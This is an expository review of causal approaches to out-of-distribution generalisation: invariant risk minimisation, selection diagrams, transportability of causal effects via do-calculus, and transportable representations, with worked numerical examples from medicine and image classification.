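# Causal transportability and invariant prediction for out-of-distribution generalisation, and their limits with high-dimensional observations

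## Distribution shift and the causal ideas used to deal with it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a statistical model learned from and the data it is used on. A model that did well in testing can begin to make mistakes when, for example, a hospital replaces its cameras or a company starts selling in another country. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability to keep performing well after such a change. One line of research on the problem draws on the study of cause and effect, on the reasoning that causes usually keep producing their effects when circumstances change, while many correlations disappear.

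*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a hypothetical neural network trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can reduce its training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments. An environment here is a set of conditions (a place, a period, a population) under which data are collected.

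Real systems make the same mistake as that hypothetical network. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal. A few photographs are weak evidence, so the main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal moves past. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine other locations. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these errors to 8% and 20%, although the relative gap grew slightly. The mix of species was similar at the old and new locations, so it probably does not explain the higher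 error at the new ones.

Networks have become much better since 2018, but they still rely on the shortcut. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models trained on images paired with text. One of their tests pastes cars onto town or country backgrounds next to a misleading object, such as a cow or a traffic light, and scores each model on the combination it handles worst. Model size had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ordinary photographs, but only 0.05 with this worst-case score.

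### What ordinary training assumes

Most machine learning uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training examples, each an input x with a label y, and a loss ℓ that measures how bad a prediction is, ERM pools all the examples and picks the predictor f that minimises the average loss:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The justification is a theorem that assumes the training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, suitable learning algorithms approach the lowest error achievable on that distribution, given enough data. Nothing in the formula distinguishes the shape of a cow from the grass under it, since using either lowers the loss.

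The common practice of shuffling data before splitting it makes the assumption that training and test data share a distribution look safer than it is. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass and removes information about what stayed the same from writer to writer.

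For OOD generalisation the goal has to change. Write R^e(f) for the expected loss of predictor f in environment e. The aim is then to minimise

R_OOD(f) = max over e in E of R^e(f)

where E is the set of all environments that matter, including some that supplied no training data. A classifier that errs on 1% of pasture photographs and 60% of beach photographs has a worst-case error of 60%, however rare beaches are. The hard part is deciding what belongs in E. If it contains only the training environments, nothing protects the model on the beach. If it contains every conceivable distribution, including one in which somebody has swapped the words "cow" and "camel", no predictor can do well. A causal model gives a way to draw the line, because it lets a researcher state which parts of the world may change.

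### Causes, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Each equation, together with its noise distribution, is a mechanism. The causal graph draws an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Arjovsky and colleagues use a chain of three variables, X₁ → Y → X₂:

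- X₁ := noise with variance σ²
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so we cannot rearrange the equation as we would in algebra. For example, X₁ could be exposure to an infection, Y the severity of the illness and X₂ the reading on a thermometer.

Suppose the task is to predict Y, and the two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A regression on X₁ alone, the cause of Y, has a coefficient of 1 in both environments, but if the regression includes X₂, its coefficients differ between environments. With X₂ alone, the coefficient is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second. With both variables, the coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂.

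ERM will nevertheless use the thermometer, because doing so reduces error in the training environments. At σ² = 10, the two-variable rule has a mean squared error of 0.91, against 10 for the rule that uses X₁ alone. If a clinic uses a bad thermometer, with a noise variance of 100 instead of 1, the error of the two-variable rule rises to about 83, while that of the X₁ rule stays at 10. If E allows arbitrary changes to X₂, the error of any rule that uses X₂ has no upper limit, and the rule Y = X₁ is the only one with a finite worst case. But its error is eleven times as large when the thermometer hasn't changed, so it is worth using only where the thermometer really might change.

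Breaking the thermometer is an intervention. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(X₂ = x) means replacing the equation for X₂ with the constant x and leaving every other equation alone. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define P(y | do(x)) as the distribution of Y in the modified model. It can differ from the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x). A high reading is evidence of severe illness, so P(y | x₂) depends on x₂. Holding the thermometer over a candle doesn't make the patient ill, so P(y | do(x₂)) equals P(y). Setting X₁, however, changes the distribution of Y. Milder, "soft" interventions alter a variable's function or noise without fixing its value. Most differences between real environments are probably soft interventions, and often no one knows which mechanism they have changed.

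A graph also implies which variables carry information about one another, through a rule called d-separation. In a chain such as X₁ → Y → X₂, the two ends are dependent, but they become independent once Y is known. For example, once the severity of the illness is known, the exposure adds nothing to a prediction of the temperature. Two effects of a common cause are likewise dependent until the cause is known. When two variables have a common effect, as in A → C ← B, they can be independent, but knowing C makes them dependent. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is two independent coin tosses and a witness who testifies that at least one coin landed tails. Given that testimony, learning that the first coin was heads implies that the second was tails.

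This matters for images because a photograph is a common effect of the animal, the scenery and the light, and a classifier always conditions on the photograph. So even if cows were equally common in every landscape, the background would help the classifier decide what a blurred brown patch is likely to be.

### Which part of the distribution changes

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x), and a shift can affect either factor. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, a new clinic may see older patients, but patients of a given age and history have the same risk as before. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the old rule is wrong even for familiar inputs. Label shift is a change in P(y), which for the clinic would mean that the disease has become more common. All three are changes to the same joint distribution, and a single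 event often causes several of them.

Which kind of shift is more common depends on the data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 169 pairs of source and target environments in tables of census and traffic records where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In at least 80% of the pairs, changes in P(y | x) accounted for most of the loss. For income predictors moved from California to Puerto Rico, the share was 89%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is missing columns, since the census table does not record local economic conditions, which affect income. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues report the same pattern over 7,650 pairs, but report that changes in P(x) dominate for images.

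The result for images is consistent with the cow on the beach, even though the link between cows and grass broke there. Whether the distribution of the label shifts depends on what it is conditioned on. It hardly changes given the whole photograph, because anyone can see that the animal is a cow, but it changes a great deal given only the background colour. A network that has reduced the image to its background has therefore turned a harmless covariate shift into a concept shift.

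A learned rule may not transfer even if P(y | x) stays fixed. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that learning from finite data favours simple functions that fit well where training inputs are dense. The same function may fit badly where the new inputs lie.

Their main subject is whether a task predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. In some tasks the input causes the output, as when a biologist predicts from a genetic sequence how a cell will splice it. There P(y | x) is the mechanism, and a change in P(x) gives no reason to expect P(y | x) to change. In other tasks the output causes the input. In handwriting recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image from which a program must identify the digit. The mechanism is then P(x | y), and P(y | x) also depends on how common each label is. Suppose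 a sign in retinal photographs appears in 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. If half the patients have the disease, a patient with the sign has a 90% chance of having it. If one in ten has the disease, Bayes' rule gives a chance of only 50%, even though P(x | y) is the same in both populations.

The causal direction between image and label is not always obvious. Liu and colleagues treat the label as something people construct by looking at the image, which would make the image the cause. That fits photographs tagged by hired annotators better than it fits handwritten digits, whose writers knew what they meant to write. Even for digits, *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) observes that the class "7" is a coarse summary of the brain states that drive the hand. Writers in some countries put a bar through their sevens, so a new mix of writers can change P(x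 | y) while the process that turns intentions into handwriting stays the same.

Hidden influences on the image complicate matters further. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a system for detecting diabetic eye disease whose performance varied across eleven clinics in Thailand. Room lighting and worn cameras affected the photographs without affecting the disease. If staff in one clinic tend to leave the light on for patients with poor sight, brightness helps predict the diagnosis there but perhaps nowhere else. The distribution of the whole photograph given the disease then differs between clinics. The part of the image that lighting and cameras do not affect, such as whether a blood vessel is damaged, still has the same distribution given the disease. In their other medical example, a model predicts disease from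 a battery of tests that reflect both its causes and its effects, and the probability of disease given its direct causes is stable. An algorithm that enforces one of these two kinds of stability on a problem where the other holds may discard good features and keep bad ones.

### The premise, and why pixels strain it

All of this rests on one assumption about the world: mechanisms change separately, so when one changes most of the others stay fixed. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, illustrate it with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, P(A), but the physics that makes high places cold is the same, so P(T | A), the temperature given the altitude, should be nearly identical. Factor the same data the other way, as P(T)P(A | T), and both terms differ between the countries.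 The general version splits the joint distribution into one factor per mechanism:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

A small change in conditions should then alter only a few factors. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, and claim only that changes "tend to" be sparse and "usually" leave some factors unchanged. This is an empirical assumption that is reasonable for physics but less secure for institutions that rewrite several rules at once.

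Sparse changes in mechanisms are useful only to someone who has measured the right variables. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies hidden confounders, which are unmeasured variables that influence both the input and the outcome. In its simulation, the average of one hidden variable differs between environments. Y rises with X inside every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes down, and several methods designed for OOD generalisation made much the same error as ERM. Only one mechanism had changed, as the hypothesis predicts, but because the hidden variable was missing from the data, P(x), P(y), P(x | y) and P(y | x) could all change together.

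Raw images, text and sensor data do not come with their causal variables already identified. Such observations are called high-dimensional because each consists of a great many numbers. A colour image 299 pixels square, the size Beery and colleagues fed to their classifier, contains 268,203 of them, and none is useful to treat as a cause. The causal variables S₁, …, Sₙ are things like the species of the animal, its pose and the position of the sun, and the pixels X are a complicated joint function of them all, X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ). If a finger pushes a cube off a table, the positions of two objects change and so do thousands of pixels. If a cloud covers the sun, one variable changes and every pixel may change with it. Similarly, a reviewer's mood can affect the phrasing of an entire product review.

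So a hypothesis that is plausible for the S variables is false for the pixels, and an arrow from one pixel to another has no sensible meaning. Before the methods can be applied to raw data, someone has to find the variables. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) treats that search as a central part of scientific discovery, which suggests how demanding this requirement is.

In transportability theory, the researcher assumes a causal graph, marks the mechanisms that may differ between environments (a selection diagram), and derives from it what can be computed for the new setting. Invariant prediction methods compare data from several environments and keep the relations that hold in all of them. Later methods, such as invariant risk minimisation, also learn the features.

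## What a causal graph allows to be carried to a new setting

A randomised trial measures a treatment's effect on the people who took part. Someone who wants to use the result elsewhere often has only records from there, in which people chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) formalised this problem in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*. Researchers can run experiments in a source environment but can only observe the target environment, and they want to know which effects in the target they can compute. Earlier work mostly described "threats", or what can go wrong when a result is applied in a new setting, while Pearl and Bareinboim sought conditions that justify the transfer.

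### The selection diagram

The theory starts from two structural causal models, one for each environment, with the same causal graph. A variable has the same direct causes in both, but its equation or its noise may differ. The selection diagram is a copy of the shared graph with one addition: an arrow S → V into every variable V whose mechanism might differ. S works as a switch. At one setting the model generates source data, and at the other setting, s′, it generates target data. If P stands for probabilities in the source and P′ for probabilities in the target, then

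P′(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s′)

An S node on a variable only allows that its mechanism may differ between the two environments. Leaving the node out is the stronger assumption, because the mechanism is then assumed to be exactly the same in both. If every variable has an S node, no mechanism is assumed to be shared, and the source experiment is useless. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that knowing which mechanisms are shared is more demanding than knowing enough to draw a causal graph for a single environment.

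The source and target can share a graph even if X affects Y only in the source. The diagram keeps the arrow from X to Y, and an S node on Y shows that the mechanism determining Y may differ between the two environments, so X may have no effect in the target. The basic theory does not cover arrows that point in opposite directions in the two environments.

An effect is transportable if the diagram and the data determine its value in the target. More exactly, its value in the target must be the same in any two models that fit the diagram and produce the same observational data in both the source and the target, and the same results for every experiment in the source. A single pair of such models with different values for the effect shows that it isn't transportable. The definition assumes unlimited data, so sampling error is a separate problem.

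### One change in Z, three formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the idea with three stories about a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York. In each, a third variable, Z, has a different distribution in the two cities. The stories contain no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Treatment succeeds in 30% of people with Z = 0 and 60% of people with Z = 1. In Los Angeles, 80% of people have Z = 0, so the overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. In New York, only 40% of people have Z = 0, and among those who already take the treatment by choice, 30% do. What would the success rate be if everyone in New York were treated?

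**Z is age.** Let Z = 0 mean young and Z = 1 mean old. Age affects both the outcome and people's tendency to seek treatment, and the cities differ only in their age distributions, so the one S node points at Z. The rules of probability give

P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P′(y | do(x), z) · P′(z | do(x))

where the sum runs over the values of Z. Once treatment is assigned at random, the only path from S to Y goes through age. Fixing age blocks it, so the age-specific results from Los Angeles hold in New York and P′ becomes P in the first factor. Treatment does not change anyone's age, so the second factor is simply P′(z). The transport formula is therefore

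P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P′(z)

and the answer is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48. Demographers have reweighted figures in this way for over a century, under the name of standardisation. The diagram adds the condition under which it is right. If New Yorkers also differ in diet, and diet affects the outcome but nobody recorded it, then Y needs an S node of its own and the formula no longer follows.

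**Z is only a proxy for age.** Now let Z be language skill. Skill depends on age but affects neither treatment nor outcome, and neither city recorded age. Suppose that the age distributions are the same and that New Yorkers simply acquire the skill earlier in life. The S node still points at Z, but no arrow leaves Z. The path from S to the outcome is S → Z ← age → Y, which is blocked as long as nobody conditions on Z. The Los Angeles result therefore carries over without any change:

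P′(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)) = 0.36

Reweighting by skill would introduce an error, because a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill level probably differ in age, and the response to treatment depends on age.

In a variant of the proxy example, language skill differs between the two cities because their age distributions differ. The trial result then needs correcting, but skill is too imprecise a measure of age to correct it. Suppose that the young and old respond as in the age example, and that 80% of the old and 20% of the young in both cities score high on a language test. Reweighting by test score gives 0.39 for New York, but the true figure is 0.48.

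**Z lies between treatment and outcome.** In the third story, Z is a biological marker, such as cholesterol, that the treatment changes and that affects the disease. The treatment also affects the disease directly, and hidden factors influence both who takes it and who falls ill. The cities differ in how the marker responds to treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim also describe a version that compares one place at two dates. A trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers then start selling other products that lower it, and the old trial no longer describes the population.

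The derivation begins with the same sum. Its first factor again comes from Los Angeles, since fixing the treatment and the marker blocks the path from S. But treatment now changes Z, so P′(z) is the wrong weight. The right one is P′(z | do(x)), the distribution of the marker if everyone were treated. If nothing hidden affects both treatment and marker, New Yorkers who chose the treatment already show what that distribution looks like:

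P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P′(z | x)

This gives 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51. If some hidden factor does affect both, a small trial in New York could measure the marker's response directly, without waiting to see who falls ill.

| What Z is | Weights on the rates 0.3 and 0.6 | Success rate in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 40% and 60%, from all New Yorkers | 0.48 |
| Proxy for age | 80% and 20%, from Los Angeles | 0.36 |
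| Between treatment and outcome | 30% and 70%, from treated New Yorkers | 0.51 |

The trial results and the change in Z are the same in every row. Statistics on X, Y and Z from one city cannot show which row applies, because the age story can generate any distribution that the proxy story can. Comparing the cities sometimes helps. If only the mechanism for language skill differs, treatment and outcome must have the same joint distribution in both cities. Researchers can check this to rule out a wrong diagram, but not to confirm the right one.

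### A case that no data can settle

Some effects are not transportable at all. The smallest example has a treatment X that affects an outcome Y, a hidden variable U that affects both, and an S node on Y. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove the point by constructing two models. Every variable is 0 or 1. U is a fair coin toss, and in both models X = U, so exactly the people with U = 1 take the treatment. S is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. The models differ only in the equation for the outcome, where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both":

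- Model 1: Y = X ⊕ U ⊕ S
- Model 2: Y = S or (X ⊕ U)

In the source, both models' equations for Y reduce to Y = X ⊕ U. When people choose X for themselves, X equals U, so Y is always 0. When an experimenter treats everyone, Y is 1 for the half of the population with U = 0. In the target, Y is 1 for everybody in the observational data under either model. The two models differ only in the results they predict for an experiment in the target, which nobody can run.

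| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source, ordinary records: share with Y = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source, everyone treated | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Target, ordinary records | 1 | 1 |
| Target, everyone treated | 1/2 | 1 |

A larger sample would not help, since the models imply the same distribution for all the data that could be sampled. The effect cannot be identified because the graph has both the hidden variable U and an S node on Y. Without U, the effect could be computed from the target's own records, because P′(y | do(x)) would equal P′(y | x). The trial result would carry over unchanged if there were no S node on Y. An S node on X does not cause this problem, because it means that different people take the treatment in the two environments, and randomisation removes that difference.

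### Deciding every case

For larger graphs, researchers need a systematic method such as Pearl's do-calculus, which has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Each rule applies if a d-separation condition holds in a copy of the graph with certain arrows removed.

1. Drop an observation if it carries no information about the outcome, given everything else in the expression.
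2. Replace an action, do(z), with the observation z if Z and the outcome are related only through Z's effect on it.
3. Drop an action if it has no effect on the outcome.

The three examples have already used all three rules of do-calculus. Rule 1 removed S from the age-specific results. Rule 3 replaced P′(z | do(x)) with P′(z) when z was age, and rule 2 replaced it with P′(z | x) when z was the marker.

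To transport an effect, one starts from P(y | do(x), s′) and rewrites it until no term contains both an S and a do. The source experiments supply the terms without S, and the target's records supply the terms without do. Take a chain in which X affects W, W affects Z and Z affects Y, with hidden factors behind both X and Y and an S node on Z. The result is

P′(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · Σ_w P(w | do(x)) · P′(z | w)

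Researchers in the target setting need to measure only how Z depends on W, not the treatment or the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim regard this guidance about what to measure and where as the main strength of such formulas.

However, the rules do not specify the order in which to apply them, so a failed attempt may mean that the problem is impossible or that a step was missed. The 2011 and 2014 papers offer a simpler test that works backwards from the outcome towards the treatment, but it misses some transportable effects. *A General Algorithm* covers these with a procedure called sID. It splits the graph into clusters of variables that share hidden causes, which splits the target effect into one factor per cluster. For each factor, it checks whether the target's records are enough to compute it, and whether the source experiment gives a value that holds in both environments. If every factor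 passes at least one check, the procedure multiplies the factors and returns the formula.

Bareinboim and Pearl prove that sID is sound, meaning that any formula it returns is correct, and complete, meaning that if it fails, no formula exists. Whenever it fails, the graph contains a pattern they call an s-hedge. For any graph with this pattern, one can construct two models that match on all the data but have different effects. The two-variable example above is the simplest s-hedge. The pattern can also occur well upstream of the outcome, so an effect may not be transportable even if the diagram has no S node on Y. The do-calculus is complete in the same sense, so no other set of rules could transport more from the same assumptions.

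Most applied work looks only for a set of variables to adjust for, as in the age example. An effect may still be transportable if no such set is found. *Generalizing experimental findings* (2022) covers cases where no adjustment works but another strategy does, such as the front-door criterion, which uses a measured variable that carries the whole effect of the treatment.

The completeness results apply only to problems in which the researcher has a selection diagram and assumes nothing about the form of the equations. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a "worst case analysis", since any variable might change the effect of any other, and they note that assumptions such as additivity can allow further transfers. The theorems also do not establish whether the diagram is correct.

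### Combining several sources

Two source environments can sometimes supply together what neither can supply alone. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, consider a drug X that affects a biomarker Z, which affects survival Y. Hidden factors influence who takes the drug. At hospital A the marker responds to the drug as it does in the target, but survival may depend on the marker differently. At hospital B the reverse is true. The overall effect is not transportable from either hospital, but its two halves are:

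P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P_A(z | do(x)) · P_B(y | do(z))

Suppose the drug brings the marker into the normal range for 60% of patients at A, and survival at B is 0.9 with a normal marker and 0.5 otherwise. Predicted survival in the target is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. An ordinary meta-analysis, which averages the overall effects from the two hospitals, would include the part of each result that does not apply to the target. But the transport method needs an experiment at B that sets the marker directly, which is impractical for many markers.

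The paper gives a sound and complete algorithm for any number of sources. Transport now fails only if an obstacle is present in every source, so sources are more useful when they differ from the target in different ways. If all the sources have the same selection diagram and the effect is not transportable from one, adding the others increases the sample size but does not make the effect transportable.

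Researchers can rarely manipulate every variable. *Generalizability in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, 2014) extends the algorithm to several sources with limited experiments in each. In one of its examples, researchers could manipulate two variables. The effect is transportable if they experiment on one variable in the first source and the other in the second, whereas experiments on both variables in either source alone would not be enough.

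### Effects that transfer for reasons the diagram leaves out

Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, object that selection diagrams require too much of medical researchers. Suppose a trial finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease, and the target population differs in diet and genes, which nobody measured. Heart disease then needs an S node. An analyst who relies on the diagram alone probably has to conclude that the trial supports no prediction for the target population, although most doctors would predict that homeopathy has no effect there either.

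The objection depends on a distinction between two meanings of "the same effect". Researchers use selection diagrams to look for groups of people in which the outcome has the same distribution in both populations, with and without treatment. This requires them to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. Clinical researchers usually make the weaker assumption that a measure such as the risk ratio is the same, so they need to account only for what changes the size of the effect. With codeine, for example, they might need to account for patients' variants of a gene involved in drug metabolism, but not for every other cause of the side effect. In the biomarker example, the effect is transportable only by adjusting for something the treatment changes. Huitfeldt and colleagues also say that they know of no published case with a convincing argument that an effect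 has this property.

The problem with the weaker assumption is that the answer depends on which effect measure is assumed constant. Huitfeldt illustrated this elsewhere with a trial of Russian roulette, and *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (Cinelli and Pearl, 2020) discusses the example in reply. In Los Angeles, 17.5% of those assigned to play die during the trial, against 1% of the others. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. If the risk difference is constant, forcing everyone in New York to play would bring mortality to 21.5%. If the risk ratio is constant, mortality would be 87.5%, and if the ratio of survival rates is constant, it would be 20.8%. Huitfeldt and colleagues prefer the survival ratio for harmful treatments, on the grounds that certain simple biological mechanisms would keep it constant.

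Cinelli and Pearl agree that a diagram with only X, Y and an S node on Y permits no prediction. Their answer is to describe the mechanism in more detail. Death has two causes here, poor health H and, for players, a loaded chamber B. They write the outcome as

Y = H or (X and B)

and put the S node on H alone. They also assume that health and luck are independent. Among people who would otherwise survive, the game then kills the same share in both cities, and the trial reveals that share: (0.175 − 0.01)/0.99 = 1/6, as one would expect from a revolver with six chambers. In New York 5% die anyway and a sixth of the remaining 95% die from the game, which makes 20.8%.

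Both sides arrive at the same number, so they disagree about where to state the assumption. Writing it as an equation helps show when it fails. If the game could save people who would otherwise have died, the data from Los Angeles would give only a range for New York, from 16.8% to 20.8%. A second trial can settle which value is right and also test the assumption. If 10% of non-players and 25% of players die in Chicago, the two trials together imply that the game saves nobody and kills a sixth of those who would otherwise survive. If Chicago's death rate without the game were 5% instead, the same calculation would give a negative probability of being saved, and we would have to reject the assumption.

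Cinelli and Pearl also tried the method on three real trials of vitamin A supplements for children. From a trial in Aceh, Indonesia, and the survival rate of untreated children in West Java, they predicted that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive. The actual figure was 96.8%, compared with 95.4% without treatment. Adding Aceh's improvement of 0.3 percentage points would have given 95.7%. They then used both Indonesian trials to correctly predict 98.9% survival among treated children in a district of Nepal, though this was not a hard test because 98.5% of untreated children there survived. The model treats every death as one that vitamin A could in principle prevent, such as a death from measles. Cinelli and Pearl warn that the result may fail where many children die of other causes, because a separate cause of death breaks the independence the calculation depends on.

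The reply shows that structural models can express what a plain selection diagram leaves out. It does less to answer the practical complaint, because someone still has to know how the causes combine, and outside examples like Russian roulette they often have to guess.

### What the researcher has to supply

The algorithms take the selection diagram as given. Data cannot provide all of it, because two environments can have identical distributions of every measured variable and still differ in their mechanisms, as Pearl and Bareinboim pointed out in 2011. Algorithms that infer causal graphs from data may help with the arrows. But each missing S node is an assumption that a mechanism is the same in both environments, and someone who knows the subject, such as an economist or a doctor, has to defend it. Where that knowledge is incomplete, the theory can still help identify which assumption a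 conclusion depends on.

The formulas also require variables that someone has named and measured. In the age example, the analyst looks up the success rate for each age group and counts how many New Yorkers belong to it, so every group in New York must also appear in the trial. This is easy with two age groups but practically impossible if Z is a photograph, because no two patients will have the same one. A neural network can make counting possible again by compressing the photograph into a few numbers. But those numbers have no labels, so the analyst doesn't know whether they behave like age, in which case reweighting is correct, or like language skill, in which case it introduces error.

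## Carrying a predictor to a setting without labelled data

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually wants P′(y | x), the probability of a disease given what a doctor or camera has recorded, rather than a treatment effect. It may have no labelled cases of its own. Selection diagrams also apply to this problem. The sources now supply ordinary labelled data instead of trial results, the target supplies no data, and S nodes again point to the mechanisms that may differ.

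### A test for choosing features

Let Z be the features that a predictor uses. If d-separation makes the label Y independent of the S nodes given Z, then

P′(y | z) = P(y | z)

and the predictor can move to the target unchanged. This condition is called S-admissibility.

Take the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ again, where X₁ is exposure to an infection, Y the severity of the illness and X₂ a thermometer reading. Suppose only the thermometers differ between environments, so the one S node points at X₂. The only path from S to Y is S → X₂ ← Y, which is blocked unless we condition on X₂. P(y | x₁) is therefore the same in both environments. Conditioning on X₂ opens the path, because X₂ is a common effect of Y and S. P(y | x₁, x₂) may then differ between environments, since a reading of 39 °C on a broken thermometer doesn't indicate the same severity as it would on an accurate one.

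Which features are safe depends on where the S node points. If only the exposure mechanism differs, X₁ and X₂ together are safe, but X₂ alone is not, since the same temperature suggests a milder illness where severe cases are rare. If the S node points at Y, no set of features passes the test. The test also requires the whole distribution of Y given the features to stay the same, so if only the noise in Y differs, X₁ fails even though the best average prediction is still Y = X₁.

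### Features computed from other features

A neural network computes features R = φ(X) from its inputs X, and these may not transfer even if the inputs do. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, call a representation R transportable if the diagram and the source data determine P′(y | r) for every value r.

A simple count can fail this test. Suppose that 20% of patients with only a cough have a disease, as do 80% of patients with only a rash, and that these rates are the same everywhere. A program records only the number of symptoms. Among patients with one symptom, the disease rate can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on what share of them have the rash. The count leaves out which symptom a patient has, and that information is what made the rates stable. If the program instead counted a cough as 1 and a rash as 2, each combination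 would have its own score, and the representation would be transportable. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim conclude that covariate shift, in which P(y | x) stays fixed, does not guarantee that a representation of x transfers.

Their procedure for deciding the general case has three steps:

1. Solve φ(X) = r for the inputs. Some inputs have only one possible value given r, some are merely restricted, and the rest can take any value.
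2. Treat the inputs with one possible value as observed. Add a node to the diagram for the restriction on the others, with arrows from the inputs it restricts.
3. Run an existing transport algorithm on the enlarged diagram.

In their main example, a representation of four inputs reveals X₁, X₃ and the ratio X₂/X₄. The relation between R and Y generally differs between environments, but two sources together supply what is needed:

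P′(y, x₂, x₄ | x₁, x₃) = P₁(y, x₂ | x₁, x₃) · P₂(x₄ | y, x₁, x₂, x₃)

Summing over the pairs (x₂, x₄) with the right ratio, and normalising, gives P′(y | r). In simulations, ERM on the pooled data did only slightly better than guessing, and more data did not help. A predictor that used only X₁, the one cause of Y among the four, did better. With enough data the transport formula did better still, so using only the causes can discard useful information. However, the formula had the advantage of using the correct diagram.

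The procedure also needs an exact, solvable formula for φ, which is realistic when φ is a ratio of four numbers but not when it is a deep network that takes in a whole photograph.

### When the graph is unknown

Data from varied sources can partly replace the causal diagram. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that all environments share one unknown graph and that any mechanism that stayed the same across all the sources will also stay the same in the target. In their example, a predictor is trained on pictures of cats and dogs taken in one room in spring and summer, then used in autumn. If the rule for switching on the room's lamp was the same in spring and summer, they assume it also holds in autumn. If the rule changed between those seasons, it may change again in any way.

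Another assumption is that no relation is constant across the sources by coincidence. Under these assumptions, a representation is transportable if and only if the probability of the label given the representation is the same in every source. This justifies invariant prediction, since a researcher can check the condition without drawing a causal graph.

The drawback is that the stability assumption cannot rule out any of the sources as a possible target. If the sources are economic data from the United States and China and the target is India, an economist may know that India resembles each country in different respects. The economist can express that knowledge in a diagram but not through the stability assumption. The ratio representation, for example, was transportable because different sources supplied different parts of the formula, and it is no longer transportable without the diagram.

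### Bounding the error when there is no single answer

If P′(y | x) is not unique, it may still be possible to put an upper bound on a given predictor's error. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, look for the predictor's highest error in any target compatible with the diagram and the source data. They call this partial transportability.

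One of their simulations shows why such a bound is useful. Ten binary causes, C, determine the label Y, except that a hidden factor flips it 20% of the time. W is a noisy copy of the hidden factor, and the amount of noise differs between environments, as does the distribution of C. Z copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise, by a mechanism that never changes. The errors of three rules were:

| Rule uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | One possible target |
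|---|---|---|---|
| C and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| C, the direct causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z, an effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The rule based on an effect beats the rule based on the causes in all three environments. But the last column shows only one target, and the bound must hold for every possible target.

When the variables are discrete, the search over all possible models can be done exactly because it reduces to a finite problem. Suppose X and Y are binary, X affects Y, and a hidden factor affects both. However complicated that factor is, each person's Y responds to X in one of four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Combined with the two values of X, this gives eight groups, and a model is a list of their proportions. Finding the target where the predictor does worst is then a linear programme, with the constraints that the proportions in each source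 must reproduce its data and that proportions governed by a shared mechanism must match.

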